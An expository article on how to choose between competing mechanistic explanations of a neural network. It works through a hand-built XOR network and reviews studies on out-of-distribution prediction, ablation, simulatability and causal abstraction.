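# Choosing Between Competing Mechanistic Explanations of a Neural Network

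## What a mechanistic explanation claims, and when two of them compete

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until it does its task well, but leaves no description of how the network does it. Researchers in this field try to recover the algorithm afterwards. A *mechanistic explanation* consists of a proposed algorithm for some behaviour of the model and a claim about where in the model each step takes place.

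Sometimes two teams explain the same behaviour of the same network with different algorithms, and both algorithms reproduce the network's outputs. Three criteria help to choose between the explanations: whether each one predicts the network's behaviour on inputs that the team didn't use to build it, whether its intermediate steps match what the network computes on the way to its answer, and how simple it is.

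### A network small enough to write out

A network receives its input as a list of numbers. Each *neuron* multiplies the numbers that reach it by constants called *weights*, adds up the results and another constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer uses the results of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output. An *activation* is the number a neuron computes on a given input, or the list of numbers a larger part of the network computes.

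Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can read every weight in a neural network, compute every activation exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, and still not understand the network.

Take a network that is easy to understand. It receives two bits, a and b, and each neuron outputs 1 if its total input is above zero and 0 otherwise.

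- Neuron 1 has the total a + b − 0.5.
- Neuron 2 has the total a + b − 1.5.
- The output neuron has the total (neuron 1) − (neuron 2) − 0.5.

On the input (1, 0), neuron 1 gives 1, neuron 2 gives 0, and the output is 1. On (1, 1), both neurons give 1, the last total is −0.5, and the output is 0. The other two inputs confirm that the network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1.

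Nobody needs an experiment to understand a network with nine numbers, but researchers studying one with billions intervene on it. *Ablation* removes a part's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Setting neuron 2 to zero, or to its average of 0.25 over the four inputs, makes the network answer 1 instead of 0 on (1, 1) but leaves its other three answers correct. *Patching* replaces an activation on one input with the activation that the model computes on another. If the network runs on (1, 0) but neuron 2 is given the value it has on (1, 1), the output changes from 1 to 0.

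Most parts of a large model have little to do with any one behaviour, so researchers use such interventions to find a *circuit*, the subset of parts and connections responsible for the behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses a much-studied circuit in the language model GPT-2, which picks "Mary" as the next word in a sentence where John and Mary have gone to a store and John is handing someone a drink.

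### The algorithm and its location

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, split a mechanistic explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", its place in the network, so a circuit alone is only half of an explanation. Sun and Toneva distinguish top-down work, which proposes candidate algorithms and then looks for them in the network, from bottom-up work, which isolates a circuit and then assigns a meaning to its parts. Both halves matter for choosing between explanations, because an algorithm with no location can be checked only against the network's outputs.

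At least two natural algorithms compute XOR. Under explanation A, the network computes "a or b" and "a and b", and answers true when the first holds and the second doesn't. Under explanation B, it computes "a and not b" and "b and not a", and answers true when either holds.

| Input (a, b) | A: "a or b" | A: "a and b" | B: "a and not b" | B: "b and not a" | Output, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
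| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now add locations. Suppose A puts "a or b" at neuron 1 and "a and b" at neuron 2, while B puts "a and not b" at neuron 1 and "b and not a" at neuron 2. On (0, 0) and (1, 0) the two explanations imply the same activations. On (0, 1) and (1, 1) they don't. B's defender could swap its two locations, which would move one disagreement from (0, 1) to (1, 0), but the disagreement on (1, 1) stays: both neurons are at 1 under A and at 0 under B. In the network above they are at 1, so A is right about it and B is wrong, despite B's perfect outputs. A network with other weights could just as well make B right. (Activations in trained networks are rarely tidy 0s and 1s, so in practice someone also has to decide which values count as "true", and that decision leaves more room for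 argument than one might expect.)

### Competing, compatible, or the same thing twice

Two mechanistic explanations *compete* when they explain the same behaviour of the same model at the same level of detail and can't both be right. Many explanations that look like rivals don't compete, usually because they differ in level of detail.

The standard vocabulary comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels of analysis for information-processing systems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply them to networks. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, which for the small network is XOR. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses, and A and B are both explanations at this level. The implementation level covers the weights, the multiplications and the hardware that carries them out. A is compatible with both "It computes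 XOR" and the list of nine numbers, because these describe the network at different levels.

Levels can also nest. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, give a biological example in which a brain cell's firing is a simple step in one mechanism, while the ion channels inside the cell make up a mechanism of their own. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, similarly regard neurons, circuits and patterns across whole populations of neurons as descriptions of one computation at different scales. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also argues that mathematical theories of how networks learn are compatible with mechanistic interpretability because the two work at different levels of abstraction.

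Williams and colleagues go further. They doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. People can choose the level at which they explain a network, but once two people have chosen the same level and the same neuron, its activation on (1, 1) is either 1 or 0. So it doesn't follow from this view that A and B are both fine, each for its own purposes.

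A wider network could also run A in some of its neurons and B in others, and combine the results. Neither A nor B would then be a correct account of the whole network, though each would be true of a part. So showing that two explanations are incompatible doesn't show that one of them is correct.

The opposite mistake is to treat two wordings of the same explanation as competitors. Sun and Toneva propose that two explanations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. By this test A and B are not equivalent, because the small network implements A but not B. To see whether such differences show up in real activations, they wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva built each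 algorithm into a network and generated a hundred variants of it, for a total of 600 models, all at least 96% accurate.

They then measured how easily one could tell the algorithms apart from the models' activations alone, on a scale where 1 means that the comparison can't separate them. Variants of the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 against one another, and sorting against counting averaged 0.01. So mechanisms differ by degree, and two explanations that propose different sorting methods may compete over a detail but share the same general idea.

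### Same outputs, different steps

*Output agreement* is how often an explanation and the model give the same output. *Step-by-step faithfulness* is how closely the explanation's intermediate steps match the model's intermediate computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. B has complete output agreement with the small network but gets the network's intermediate steps wrong.

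Sorting is the textbook example of a task that different algorithms can perform with the same result. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses it to introduce a less obvious example. Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, took a network that computes absolute values exactly, with one neuron for the positive part of each number and one for the negative part. He then trained a *transcoder* on it. A transcoder is a simplified stand-in that learns to predict a layer's output from its input while keeping few of its units active. On random data, the transcoder learned the same two-part solution as the network. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else, appear about 5% of the time. The transcoder developed a unit, with no counterpart in the original network, that responded to that input and produced the whole answer at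 once.

The pressure to keep few units active caused this, because one memorised answer replaces three separate calculations. A preference for a simpler account therefore led away from the true mechanism. Olah worries that such a substitute can match the original on familiar data but differ from it on unfamiliar data. He also notes that the two have less room to differ as more steps are checked. For example, two sorting programs whose memory must match after every operation are probably the same program.

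Interventions can test the steps of an explanation, but a careless one may show only that a part matters, not what it does. Hu and colleagues distinguish *causal relevance*, the fact that changing a part changes the behaviour, from *causal role*, what the part does. Ablating neuron 2 cuts the small network's score from four correct answers to three, as both A and B imply. To distinguish between them, the researcher has to check *which* answer went wrong. A implies that it is the answer for (1, 1), and B implies that it is the answer for (0, 1). In larger models, later parts can partly compensate for an ablated one, so the measured effect reflects both the ablated part's own role and the response of the rest of the model.

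### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) present the Explanatory Virtues Framework, which centres on how to choose between two explanations that have both survived some tests of this kind. They developed it with the dispute over how networks learn group multiplication in mind. They begin with four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as a valid mechanistic one.

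- *Model-level*: it concerns the network itself. An account of the surrounding software, such as the rule for picking words from the network's probabilities, doesn't qualify.
- *Ontic*: it refers to things that exist in the model. (If the aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk, there is a causal story, but no aether.)
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it goes from cause to effect step by step without gaps. Ice cream sales and shark attacks rise together, and neither explains the other.
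- *Falsifiable*: it yields predictions that could fail.

On a strict reading, the ontic condition rules out B for the small network, because no neuron in it holds "a and not b". But nobody could know that before looking at the activations, so in practice both explanations count as competitors.

Validity is an easy standard to meet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a "straightforward explanation", valid for any network, which writes out every calculation the network performs on an input. This explanation is accurate and causal, but almost useless because it compresses nothing.

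To rank the valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. Bayesian accounts contribute accuracy and precision, among others. A precise explanation makes narrow, risky predictions. Thomas Kuhn's list adds consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness. David Deutsch requires that an explanation be hard to vary, and in the fourth tradition, good explanations appeal to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation with more of these virtues is more likely to be correct, other things equal. They rate three of the virtues as most important for choosing between explanations.

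**Simplicity** can be measured by the number of entities an explanation posits, the number of bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. Conspiracy theories show why accuracy alone is not enough, since they often account for many odd facts at once but require an enormous number of assumptions.

**Fruitfulness** is an explanation's success at predicting new data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define accuracy as P(x_T | E), the probability of the data used to build the explanation E if E is true. They define fruitfulness as P(x_I | E), the same probability for data that weren't available when E was built. Their example is general relativity, which predicted how far the sun would bend starlight before Arthur Eddington measured it in 1919. The new data may resemble the old or differ from them systematically.

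**Being hard to vary** means that one can't change the details and keep the predictions. In the Greek myth, winter comes because Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth is falsifiable (it implies winter everywhere at once, and Australia refutes it), but any other grieving god would have served equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis allows no such substitution. Formally, an explanation is hard to vary if it sits at a local maximum of

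hv(E) = log P(x_T | E) − k(E),

where k measures complexity. No small edit should improve the balance of fit against complexity.

Even XOR poses some difficulty for this. Replacing the last step of B, "either holds", with "exactly one holds" changes no outputs, because B's two intermediate values are never both true. The same replacement works in A, although the explanation then uses XOR to explain XOR. If we compare only outputs, only the complexity term distinguishes these variants. An experiment could also distinguish them by forcing the neurons into a combination that the explanation rules out on ordinary inputs. That combination is both neurons at 1 for B's two variants, and neuron 1 at 0 with neuron 2 at 1 for A's.

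Simplicity and prediction on unseen inputs, two of the three criteria for choosing between explanations, are both on this short list of virtues, where prediction on unseen inputs is called fruitfulness. Being hard to vary combines fit with simplicity, so it isn't a wholly separate requirement. The match between intermediate steps is not in the top three, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi include it elsewhere, partly through the validity conditions and partly by treating correct predictions about interventions as a form of accuracy and success on new data.

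Much then depends on what counts as data. A and B each use three operations, if "and not" counts as one, and each gets all four outputs right. If the data are only outputs on pairs of bits, the framework gives little basis for choosing between them. B fails on (1, 1) once the data include the activations of neurons 1 and 2.

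## Testing explanations on inputs where they disagree

Explanations A and B of the XOR network agree on all four possible inputs, so no comparison of outputs can separate them. Most networks accept far more inputs than anyone will ever try, though, so two explanations that match a model on every input tried so far may still disagree about others. The procedure for using such disagreements is short:

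1. Write down what each explanation implies about the model's output, precisely enough that someone else could work out the prediction for any input.
2. Look for inputs on which the predictions differ.
3. Fix the test set, and the way of scoring it, before running the model.
4. Run the model and count how often each explanation is right.

A and B fail at step 2. (One could feed the network a 10 instead of a 1, but A and B are explanations about bits, and they imply nothing about 10 until someone extends them.)

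Step 3 matters because a researcher who has seen the results can usually find a reason to leave out an awkward input, or can adjust the explanation until it fits. The test inputs then become part of the data behind the explanation, and in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, success on them counts as accuracy but not fruitfulness. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with unusually strict rules, in which entrants use a model's internals to predict how it will do on altered mathematics problems. Entrants submit a program and never see the 30 test problems, which stay on the organisers' servers.

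### Why more of the same data rarely helps

A *held-out distribution* is a set of inputs that nobody used to find or fit the explanation. The inputs can be *in-distribution*, meaning of the same kind as the original data, or *out-of-distribution*, meaning systematically different from it. In-distribution inputs are easier to get, but two good explanations seldom make different predictions on them.

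Suppose two explanations each match the model on 99% of ordinary inputs. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is on at most 2% of inputs. Out of 1,000 fresh inputs, about 20 at most can help distinguish the explanations, and the other 980 only make their scores look alike. This maximum falls as the explanations become more accurate. If the researcher instead collects inputs on which the explanations disagree, and the model's output is yes or no, exactly one explanation is right on each input.

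Sometimes two explanations make the same predictions on all of the original data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical network that translates English into Spanish and has to choose between masculine and feminine words. In its training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. One neuron makes the network choose the masculine "el". The neuron could be responding to doctors or to men, and the training data can't distinguish these explanations, although only the first would mean that the network infers gender from profession. A sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse would distinguish them.

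*Position* (2026), a paper on what interpretability can learn from the training process, recommends changing the inputs so that the proposed mechanism would still work but competing shortcuts would not. The sentence about the nurse meets that standard. A sentence full of typing errors would be a poor test because it might break the network for reasons unrelated to either explanation.

### Counting brackets or nesting them

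In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately built such a case. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to label strings of brackets true or false, on training data that two different rules fit perfectly. For a string of n brackets, let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols and c(j) the number of closing ones.

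- The *counting* rule labels the string true if o(n) = c(n).
- The *nesting* rule labels it true if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

So the counting rule requires equal numbers of both brackets, and the nesting rule also requires that no bracket close before it has opened. The string `())(()` separates them:

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
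| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| o(j) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| c(j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The input has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model that only compares the totals outputs true. A model that checks nesting outputs false, because by position 3 there have been two closing brackets and only one opening bracket.

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The out-of-distribution test set contained 1,000 strings that satisfied the counting rule but not the nesting rule. Li and colleagues trained 270 models with one, two or three layers, varying the width, the random starting weights, the order of the data and the strength of *weight decay*, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. Every model labelled at least 99% of new in-distribution strings correctly, so in-distribution testing would have given no reason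 to think that the models differed.

On the test set, the models' answers differed greatly and fell into three clusters. Models in one cluster almost always answered true, as the counting rule implies, and models in another mostly answered false, as the nesting rule implies. The third cluster was unexpected. Its 18 models, all with one layer and no weight decay, answered true if the string began with an opening bracket and false otherwise. Not every model followed its cluster's rule exactly. Sixty-six models followed the counting rule without exception on the test set, but only three did so for the nesting rule, and about a tenth of all models followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of the strings.

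Every properly nested string has equal counts, so whenever the two rules disagree, the nesting rule answers false and the counting rule answers true. A model that answered false to anything unfamiliar would therefore get a perfect nesting score. Outputs on this test set can show that a model doesn't count, but they are weaker evidence that it checks nesting.

### Reading the rule off the attention pattern

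Li and colleagues wanted to predict which rule each model would follow before they saw its answers on the test set. They looked at *attention heads*, the parts of a Transformer that move information between positions. At each position, a head gives a weight to every position up to that point and collects information in proportion to the weights. The relevant weights here are those at the end-of-string marker, where the model gives its answer.

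Position j violates the nesting rule if o(j) < c(j), as position 3 does in the example. Li and colleagues said that a head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates the weights of violating positions from the weights of all others, whether the violating positions fall above or below it. They called a head *hierarchical* if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings. They used only in-distribution strings for the prediction.

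The guess was that a model with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on the test set. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head gave the nesting answer more than half the time. But about a third of the models that did so had no hierarchical head, so a model can follow the rule without a head that visibly tracks violations.

That is a good record, but the training settings alone predicted better. Li and colleagues scored several predictors on held-out models by AUROC, which here is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). The hierarchical heads scored 0.85, and the training settings (depth, width and weight decay) scored 0.95. The heads did better only on combinations of depth and weight decay that were absent from the data used to fit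 the predictor, where they scored 0.73 and the settings scored 0.54. The heads can still be useful for a large language model, since nobody has hundreds of related models from which to learn what its training settings imply.

### Heads that predict a rule and weaken it

A natural explanation of the nesting models is that their hierarchical heads detect the violations and the model uses their output. Li and colleagues tested this with an ablation that forced every head to spread its attention weight evenly over all available positions, which removes the attention pattern and leaves the rest of the model intact.

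The result depended on the type of head. *Violation-detecting heads* always put more weight on the violations, and models that had them followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, as expected. *Sign-matching heads* put more weight on violations only when the string's final position is itself a violation, and otherwise put more weight on the other positions. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule *more* after the ablation, so the heads had been weakening nesting behaviour. Yet their presence correlated with nesting behaviour about as strongly as the presence of violation-detecting heads did.

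So an explanation can predict a model's outputs well on unseen inputs and still misdescribe the steps that produce them. For example, someone who said "this model checks nesting, and its sign-matching heads do the checking" would predict the outputs well but be wrong about the heads.

The reversal appears when heads are sorted by their behaviour on the test strings. When Li and colleagues sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting behaviour. The two sortings differ because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the test strings. The heads that allow a forecast in advance therefore overlap only partly with the heads that weaken the rule.

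The ablations also show that tests on familiar data can be misleading. Flattening all the attention patterns reduced the models' in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average. An ablation's effect on familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on the test strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup circuits that make up for the loss on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. Whatever the cause, finding that ablating a head has no effect on familiar strings is little reason to dismiss that head.

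They repeated the prediction with 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front gives this answer, as does a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different answers for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

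Of the 59 models with a head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences, 76% moved the main auxiliary on the new ones. This is only somewhat higher than the rate for all 79 models, which the published figures imply was about two thirds. On the familiar sentences the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so a head that simply attended to the first auxiliary would have been counted too.

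Ablating these heads changed almost nothing, in or out of distribution. Attention patterns were therefore modestly predictive on the second task too, but the reversal did not recur. Li and colleagues present the reversal only as proof that one can happen.

### Is prediction enough?

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether the aim of a theory is to describe what is really there (*realism*) or only to predict what we will observe (*instrumentalism*). Li and colleagues side with the instrumentalists. They treat hierarchical structure as part of a scientific model of the network, and consider it successful if researchers can infer it from the traces it leaves and use it to predict behaviour. They compare their work to genetics, where a link between red hair and the response to painkillers is informative even though nobody thinks the hair causes the response.

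A realist can answer that, as Hu and colleagues argue, information can be present in a system without the system using it. Researchers can use activity in many parts of the visual system to decode what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Information that a network contains but doesn't use can predict the network's behaviour only while something else links the two, and that link may not hold if the model or data changes.

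The realists have the better case about how to choose between mechanistic explanations, because a mechanistic explanation includes a claim about *where* each step happens, and the sign-matching heads make that claim false. But the instrumentalists are right that we can learn which rule a model follows without knowing where it carries out the rule. That may be all someone needs to know to decide whether to rely on a model.

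### Predicting when one model will be wrong

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing which activations a language model uses helps predict if it will answer correctly after a change in the inputs that shouldn't matter. The model was mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the five tasks were picking the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary, judging whether a price lies between two bounds, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following instructions. The mechanisms for the first two tasks were well understood, and those for the other three were only partly understood.

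For each task, they started with a proposed algorithm and used patching to locate the algorithm's intermediate values in the model. They then used these locations in two ways.

*Counterfactual simulation* takes the activations that should hold an intermediate value on the new input and patches them into runs on several inputs the model is known to answer correctly. If the outputs change as the algorithm implies, the model has probably computed the value correctly, so the method predicts a correct answer. *Value probing*, which uses less compute, trains a simple classifier to read the intermediate value from the same activations and predicts a correct answer when the classifier is confident.

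Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with classifiers trained on activations chosen without regard to their role. The price task shows the pattern well. The scores are again AUROC, now for ranking correct answers above wrong ones, first on ordinary inputs and then with a different currency format:

| Method | Ordinary inputs | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
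| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Classifier on the prompt's last position | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |

The classifier on the last position did best until the currency changed. Across the shifted settings, counterfactual simulation improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods and came first in eight of the ten settings. Value probing was only occasionally competitive. On ordinary exam questions, the model's confidence beat counterfactual simulation. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how little is known about the mechanism behind such a mixed set of questions.

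Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. Li and colleagues' finding that sign-matching heads predicted a rule without supporting it need not contradict this, because the two studies predicted different things. Li and colleagues compared many models and asked which rule each would follow. A by-product of training is good enough for that, as long as it usually develops alongside the rule. Huang and colleagues followed a single model across many inputs and asked on which of them it would go wrong. A feature that plays no part in the computation need not change when the computation fails. The results are also compatible as stated, since unused features can predict behaviour even though used ones were more reliable on average when the inputs changed.

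It is not yet known how far this extends to harder reasoning. Štefánik and colleagues describe a competition in which entrants are given an olympiad mathematics problem that a model has solved, and must predict whether the model will still succeed after a specified type of change to the problem. On a small validation set, a classifier using the model's activations was right 58% of the time and one using its confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither classifier starts from an explanation of how the model solves the problem, so these figures are a baseline for predictions that do.

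### Inputs built to make the model fail

A researcher can also use a detailed explanation to construct an input on which the model should fail if the explanation is correct. This prediction is risky because, without the explanation, there would be little reason to expect the failure.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, continues text with a fixed line width. The model has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit, although it receives the text as a list of numbered chunks rather than as an image of the page. In the paper's explanation, the model counts the characters since the last line break, compares the count with the width of earlier lines and checks whether the next word fits in the remaining space. Certain attention heads find the previous line break,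 where the count starts.

The researchers found an exception in listings of changes to computer code, where some of these heads attended to the delimiter "@@". If the explanation is right, putting "@@" into ordinary prose should disrupt the count. They inserted it into a passage where the model had given the line break a probability of 0.79, and kept the line length the same. The heads then attended to the "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and the model's prediction of a line break got worse.

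To test whether any odd pair of characters would confuse the model, Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different pairs at the same places. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. A few, mostly pairs that occur in code or as delimiters, disrupted that prediction badly, and the disruption tended to be greater when the inserted pair drew more of the heads' attention. General confusion explains this pattern much less well than the proposed mechanism does. The experiment therefore supports that mechanism, but it didn't test it against a second mechanistic explanation of line-breaking.

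### Asking people to predict

In all these studies the researchers worked out the predictions themselves. If the explanation is a program, anyone can do that by running it. Many explanations are in words, however, and then the predictions depend on the reader. Tests of *simulatability* measure how well people can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the output and an explanation, and predict what the model will do when the input changes. (This is a task for people and has little in common with the patching method of the same name.)

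An explanation can do well in forward simulation by revealing the model's output. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), an earlier study of explanations for people, avoids this by having participants study examples with explanations and then predict the model's output on new inputs without explanations. A second group studies the same examples without explanations, to show how much people learn from the examples alone.

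Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a counterfactual test with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a modified question. Later they repeated the task with GPT-4's own explanation also shown. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, and confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In some cases a plausible detail in the explanation led people to abandon a correct prediction.

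The model was explaining itself in words, not mechanistically, so the small gain is weak evidence about circuits. The gap between accuracy and confidence is more worrying for anyone who judges an explanation by whether it feels illuminating. The results also depended on the test questions. Accuracy rose by six percentage points on questions with added background facts but fell by two points on one set written by a language model.

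People are slow and expensive, so researchers often have language models make the predictions instead. In Hong and Roth's *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points but a stronger model's by only about 15, largely because the stronger model could already predict many answers unaided. The paper finds that these simulators "can bypass explanations", so a high score may reflect the simulator's prior ability rather than information it gained from the explanation. A fair comparison of two explanations would give each to a separate group of equally able predictors and test both groups on inputs where the explanations disagree.

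### When a prediction fails

If the model's output on a new input contradicts an explanation, the explanation may have been wrong all along, and matched the original data by luck or because the data couldn't reveal the error. Or it may be right about the original inputs, and the model uses a different mechanism on the new ones.

The bracket models provide an example of each. Suppose a researcher explained a model by the nesting rule, and the model then answered true on every test string. The counting rule fits the model's answers on both the old and new strings, so the obvious conclusion is that the model was counting from the start.

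The 18 models that went by the first symbol can't have used that rule on the original data. It gets every true string there right but only half of the false ones, for a total of 75%, and the models scored at least 99%. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a circuit left over from early training, which the finished model suppresses on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. No one-layer model trained with weight decay ended up in the cluster, which fits this idea because weight decay tends to remove unneeded circuits.

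A simple check is to find a rule that describes the model's outputs on the new inputs and try it on the old ones. If the rule fails there, the model has switched mechanisms, unless a more complicated rule covers both sets. If it succeeds, the original explanation was probably wrong. It could still be right for the old inputs, though, because a model that checks nesting on familiar strings and counts on unfamiliar ones would produce exactly the same outputs as a model that always counts.

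To rule that out, researchers have to check whether the activations named in the explanation behave on the new inputs as they did on the old ones. Huang and colleagues' use of counterfactual simulation depends on this comparison. They assume that a model has a working mechanism for familiar inputs, and they treat signs that the mechanism has broken down as a warning that the answer is wrong. If the explanation is a simplified stand-in for part of the network, like Olah's transcoder, the network may also have worked as before while only the stand-in failed.

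Researchers should say in advance which inputs an explanation is supposed to cover. If it covers only ordinary strings, the model's behavior on strange ones doesn't refute it, but the explanation also gives no grounds for trusting the model on them. If researchers narrow the scope only after the explanation fails, they rescue it by making it harder to falsify.

### When distant inputs don't break the tie

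Even a highly varied test set may not separate two competing explanations. XOR is again a counterexample, this time with a trained network and a much larger range of inputs.

A network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained on XOR with random noise added to the inputs, is small enough that one can test every possible circuit. Several circuits each reproduce all four answers on their own, and many of them are not contained in one another. Preferring the circuit with the fewest connections doesn't narrow the choice to one, because some of them have the same number of connections.

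Since this network accepts any numbers, researchers can test the circuits on more than the four inputs. On noisy versions of those inputs, all the circuits begin to deviate from the full network, but the leading two deviate by similar amounts. These two still behave too similarly to tell apart on inputs far outside the training data, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), for which the answer should still be 1.

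Training the same network with almost no noise makes the candidate circuits differ more. One of the two leading circuits then agrees better with the full network on noisy inputs, while the other agrees better on inputs far from the training data. Some circuits give the correct XOR answer on noisy inputs where the full network gets it wrong, which counts against them because an explanation of the network should reproduce its errors. The ranking therefore depends on which inputs one counts, and the outputs provide no principled way to choose those inputs.

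## Checking each step against the model's computation

To compare an explanation's steps with a model's activations, a researcher first has to settle what counts as a match.

### When a step matches

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation's step-by-step faithfulness, over a given set of inputs, as how closely its values match the network's activations at each layer. Every stage of the explanation therefore needs a location in the network. The explanation also has to be detailed enough to run as a program, since otherwise there are no intermediate values to compare.

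An explanation's variables take values like "true" or "the second name", but activations are numbers, so we need an *alignment map*, a rule that translates activations into the values of those variables. In the XOR network, 1 means true and 0 means false. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a slightly harder case. A network receives two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. The natural explanation is that it checks each pair separately and then compares the results. In a hand-built network for this task, two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the objects in the first pair. Neither neuron alone is enough to tell whether x₁ equals x₂, but the two activations are equal exactly when the objects match. The alignment map therefore uses both neurons to determine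 the value of "the first pair matches".

Now let f₁, f₂ and so on be the steps of the model, g₁, g₂ and so on the steps of the explanation, and αᵢ the alignment map after step i. Step i is faithful if, for every activation z that the model produces just before it,

αᵢ(fᵢ(z)) = gᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(z)).

The left side is the result of running the model's step and then translating its output, while the right side is the result of translating first and then applying the explanation's step. The step is faithful only if the two sides are equal. On the input (1, 1), the output of the XOR network's first layer translates to "true, true". Explanation A gives the same value, but explanation B gives "false, false", so B's first step isn't faithful.

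Geiger and colleagues demand more than this. In the theory of *causal abstraction*, which they defend, the two routes must also agree after interventions:

τ(Run(M_j)) = Run(E_ω(j)).

Here M_j is the model after some intervention j, E_ω(j) is the explanation after the matching intervention, and τ translates the model's complete state. If someone changes a value in the model and lets it run, the translated result should equal what the explanation gives after the matching change. Interventions can test combinations of values that never occur in ordinary runs, such as neuron 2 being at 1 while neuron 1 is at 0 in the XOR network.

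### Interchange interventions

Nobody can try every intervention on a large model, so researchers mostly rely on one kind, the *interchange intervention*. This is a patch made twice, once in the model and once in the explanation. It uses two inputs, a base b and a source s, and a variable v of the explanation.

1. Run the model on s and record the activation at the place where v is supposed to be.
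2. Run the model on b with that activation in place of its own.
3. Run the explanation on b with v set to the value it has on s.
4. Compare the two outputs.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of trials in which the outputs agree. Over N trials,

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[ M(bₙ; v from sₙ) = E(bₙ; v from sₙ) ],

where 1[…] counts 1 for an agreement and 0 otherwise.

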